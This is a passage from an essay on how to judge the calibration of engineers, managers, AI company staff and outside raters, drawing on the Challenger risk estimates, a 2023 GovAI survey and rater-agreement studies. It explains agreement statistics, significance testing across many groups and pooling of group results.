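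If the true risk was around 1 in 10, the engineers underestimated it by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of 10,000. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits the last Shuttles much better than the ones they were working on. The later estimates could be too high, since the figures in the press report imply an expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights and NASA lost only one Shuttle. But with those risks, NASA would have lost one or none about a quarter of the time, so a single loss is consistent with the estimates.

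The two groups' Brier scores would have been almost the same. Over all 135 flights, an estimate of 1 in 100 for every flight would have scored 0.0146, and an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have scored 0.0148. The difference is much clearer on the logarithmic score, at 0.078 against 0.171. Lower is better on both scores.

Feynman also described how people who had watched many flights came to accept a danger. Hot gas was eroding rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design didn't allow for any erosion. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Each safe return then became an argument for launching again with the same fault. A newcomer who had only read the design might have judged the seals more accurately than someone who had attended every review.

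### Why the Shuttle doesn't settle the matter

The engineers disagreed with one another, so this case doesn't show that boards should trust engineers over managers. Feynman reports three estimates of the risk that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at the company that built the engines gave the lowest, 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. We can't tell from the Shuttle's 135 flights which engineers were right. No Shuttle was lost through a main engine failure, but the chance of that was 99% if the manufacturer's figure was correct, 64% if Marshall's was, and 26% if the risk was 1 in 100.

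The two sides also gave their figures in different circumstances. Feynman's commission interviewed people after the accident, when it was much easier to call the Shuttle dangerous, whereas the NASA document he quotes in defence of very low risk dates from February 1985. He didn't claim to know whether managers believed their number, and wrote that NASA exaggerated "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption". If managers gave the figure to reassure Congress, it can't show how well they privately judged the risk.

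The case is famous because a Shuttle blew up, and people seldom tell stories about specialists who were too pessimistic. NASA had such specialists during the Apollo programme, when it paid General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely. The answer was less than 5%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. Apollo crews then landed on six of seven attempts, and all seven crews came home. According to the same article, this experience strengthened NASA's preference for doing without numerical risk estimates, so the bad Apollo forecast may have contributed to the bad Shuttle forecast.

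The main weakness of the Shuttle comparison is that it contains only one probability from each side, both about hardware. To show that engineers are better calibrated in general, a researcher would need many claims from many organisations, chosen before anyone knew whether they were correct. Some of those claims would have to be about conduct for the result to apply to AI companies.

### What AI company staff thought developers should do in 2023

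Groups can also disagree because they hold companies to different standards. In April and May 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 92 specialists in AI safety and governance how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of these, 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers of 25 respondents from AI companies with those of 13 academics and 13 people from civil society.

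| What companies should do | AI company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Accept scrutiny from other AI companies | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a government body before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify the people a release would affect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

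Company staff supported safety practices most strongly overall, but they were less supportive than academics and civil society of warning governments. They also agreed less strongly that a company should pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else. None of the differences on single statements was statistically significant, and with 50 statements and such small groups, some gaps of this size will appear by chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that staff favour safeguards that leave the company in charge.

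The overall difference was statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The test compares every value from one group with every value from the other and counts how often the first is higher. If each person had one average score, the 25 company staff and 13 academics would make only 325 pairs, but the published count is 325,295. The researchers must therefore have compared individual ratings, of which each person gave about 45. Someone who agrees with one safety practice will probably agree with others, so 45 ratings from one person contain much less information than ratings from 45 people. If one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, all 45 are equivalent to fewer than five independent ratings.

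The respondents from companies were also not typical employees, because the researchers had picked people with a record in safety and governance. Product staff might have answered very differently. The statements were broad, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that people would have agreed less if the statements had specified exactly what a company must do.

These answers are now out of date, as Anthropic has since made and then dropped a pledge to pause. Later studies that separate insiders from others have asked about different topics or included few insiders. The 2026 economic forecasts by Karger and colleagues don't cover conduct, and the MIT Delphi study included only nine insiders.

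None of this measures accuracy, since no event can prove that a company *should* notify the government, but it does affect how to read accusations. An academic and an employee who know the same facts about a launch may disagree about whether the company behaved badly, because only one of them thinks the company had a duty to warn anybody.

### When raters agree and when they don't

Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. Two studies of outside raters show how large the difference can be.

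*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined what AI developers had reported about matters such as bias, privacy and energy use. Coders scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic. A 0 meant the report described no evaluation, a 1 meant it mentioned one vaguely, and a 3 meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand what the developer had done. Two coders independently scored 390 of these report-topic pairs. They gave the same score 85% of the time and differed by more than one point only 15 times.

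In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models gave to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and other problems. After practising together for 90 minutes, they rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight points, including how much harm it could do and how clearly the model stated its limits.

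| | Reuel and colleagues | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two of 16 volunteers per item | Three psychiatrists |
| What they judged | How fully a developer had reported an evaluation | How safe and helpful an answer was |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.75 for reports at release, 0.83 for later ones | 0.15 |
| Intraclass correlation | – | 0.27 |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

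α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is what researchers would find if they shuffled all the scores at random among the cases. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and more disagreement than chance gives a negative number. When the scores have an order, larger gaps between them count as greater disagreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions.

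The correction matters a great deal when misconduct is rare. Suppose two auditors each read the same 100 test records to decide whether the company skipped a step, and they disagree on ten. If each finds a skipped step in half the records, alpha is about 0.80. If each finds one in only five records, and no record is flagged by both, they still agree on 90% of the records, but alpha is about −0.05.

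The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Rater variance arises because some raters are stricter than others, and the remainder comes from their disagreements about particular cases. In the psychiatrists' study, only about 27% of the variation came from the answers themselves, which means a single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of about 0.27. Under a common guideline, reliability below 0.40 is poor. Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability because their differences partly cancel out. The average of these three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.52, and the average from nine similar psychiatrists would reach about 0.77.

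A stable average may still not represent anyone's opinion. When rating how clearly a model stated its limits, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including almost all of those a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy. They would probably have agreed about whether an answer contained the reminder.

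Disagreement was also among the highest on answers about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. Two employees at an AI company could similarly agree that a test lasted three days but disagree about whether that was safe. A survey that collected only their safety judgements would not record their agreement about the test's length.

The two studies differ in more than the kind of judgement, and neither used AI company staff. Still, their results fit the common-sense expectation that people agree more about what a document contains than about whether something is good enough.

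High agreement still doesn't show that the raters are right. Reuel and colleagues scored whether developers had reported an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. If a company invented a detailed result, two careful coders could both give it a 3. They could also both give a 0 to a company that had done the work but hadn't reported it. One developer told the researchers that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". An insider might know the figures that the coders could only record as missing.

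If people give different answers to a question that has one correct answer, and they all understand it the same way, at least one of them is wrong. If the two auditors give opposite answers about ten of the 100 records, at least ten of their 200 answers are wrong. They could also both be wrong about the other 90 records, for example because they relied on the same falsified log.

### Testing one group's calibration

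A board that collects probabilities and outcomes can check whether a particular group is well calibrated. Suppose safety staff give a 30% probability to each of twenty claims, for example that the company will miss a given deadline in its own safety framework, and nine prove true. If the staff are well calibrated, the board should expect six. The standard deviation, which measures how far luck typically moves the count, is

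√(20 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 2.05

The excess of three is about 1.5 standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated group would see nine or more of its claims come true about 11% of the time, so the result is too weak to show that safety staff underestimate misconduct. If the same share (45%) came true among 80 claims, the excess would be 2.9 standard deviations, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The board needs about 77 independent claims to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of this size.

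Now suppose product staff also give twenty claims 30%, and six come true. This would not show that product staff are better calibrated than safety staff, because luck affects both counts and the difference between the safety staff's nine and the product staff's six is only about one standard deviation. The board should test that difference directly, ideally by having both groups judge the same claims.

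### Many groups, many false alarms

The four pairs at the start of this section make eight groups. If the board tests each group on six kinds of judgement, it will run 48 tests. With the usual 5% threshold, it should expect two or three false alarms even if every group is perfectly calibrated. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 91%. Someone who reads the results will easily find an explanation for a false alarm, such as a reason why former employees can't judge intentions.

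The simplest protection is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Schuett and colleagues used a slightly less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the strongest result with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next strongest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. Such corrections make real errors much harder to detect. With 48 tests, at least 14 of the 20 claims would have to come true before the board could call safety staff miscalibrated. If their 30% claims came true 45% of the time, the board would notice only about one time in fifty. The lack of significant differences on single statements in the GovAI survey is therefore poor evidence that company staff and academics agreed about each one.

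A board can lose less statistical power by choosing a few comparisons before it sees any results and publishing the list, as the GovAI researchers did with their analysis plan. A sensible first choice would be to compare how accurately engineers and managers judge claims about safety tests.

Pooling offers another way to deal with small groups. Instead of asking whether each group passes a test, the researcher moves each group's result towards the average of all the groups, and moves it further when the group has less data:

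estimate = w × the group's own result + (1 − w) × the overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the groups' true rates typically differ, and s is how far luck typically moves one group's result. Suppose that 33% of the claims given a 30% probability come true across the company, but 45% do among safety staff. If τ is five percentage points, then with twenty claims from safety staff w is about 0.18 and their pooled estimate is 35%. With 200 claims, w rises to about 0.7 and the estimate to 41%. Pooling therefore shrinks most differences caused by luck to almost nothing, but largely preserves a difference that persists through a lot of data.

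Reuel and colleagues used a model of this kind to compare developers, countries and regions, some of which had few reports. The model couldn't give reliable estimates for the labour of data workers and content moderators, on which hardly any developer had reported. A board would face the same difficulty with misconduct that almost never comes to light. It would also struggle to estimate τ from a handful of groups, and if its estimate was too low, it would treat real differences between them as luck.

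Pooling can also hide a small group that knows more. If three engineers who run a test are right about it far more often than their colleagues, but have judged only ten claims, pooling will move their score close to the company average. The board could allow for this by deciding beforehand which teams have direct access to which facts, then moving each team's result towards the average for teams with similar access instead of the company average.
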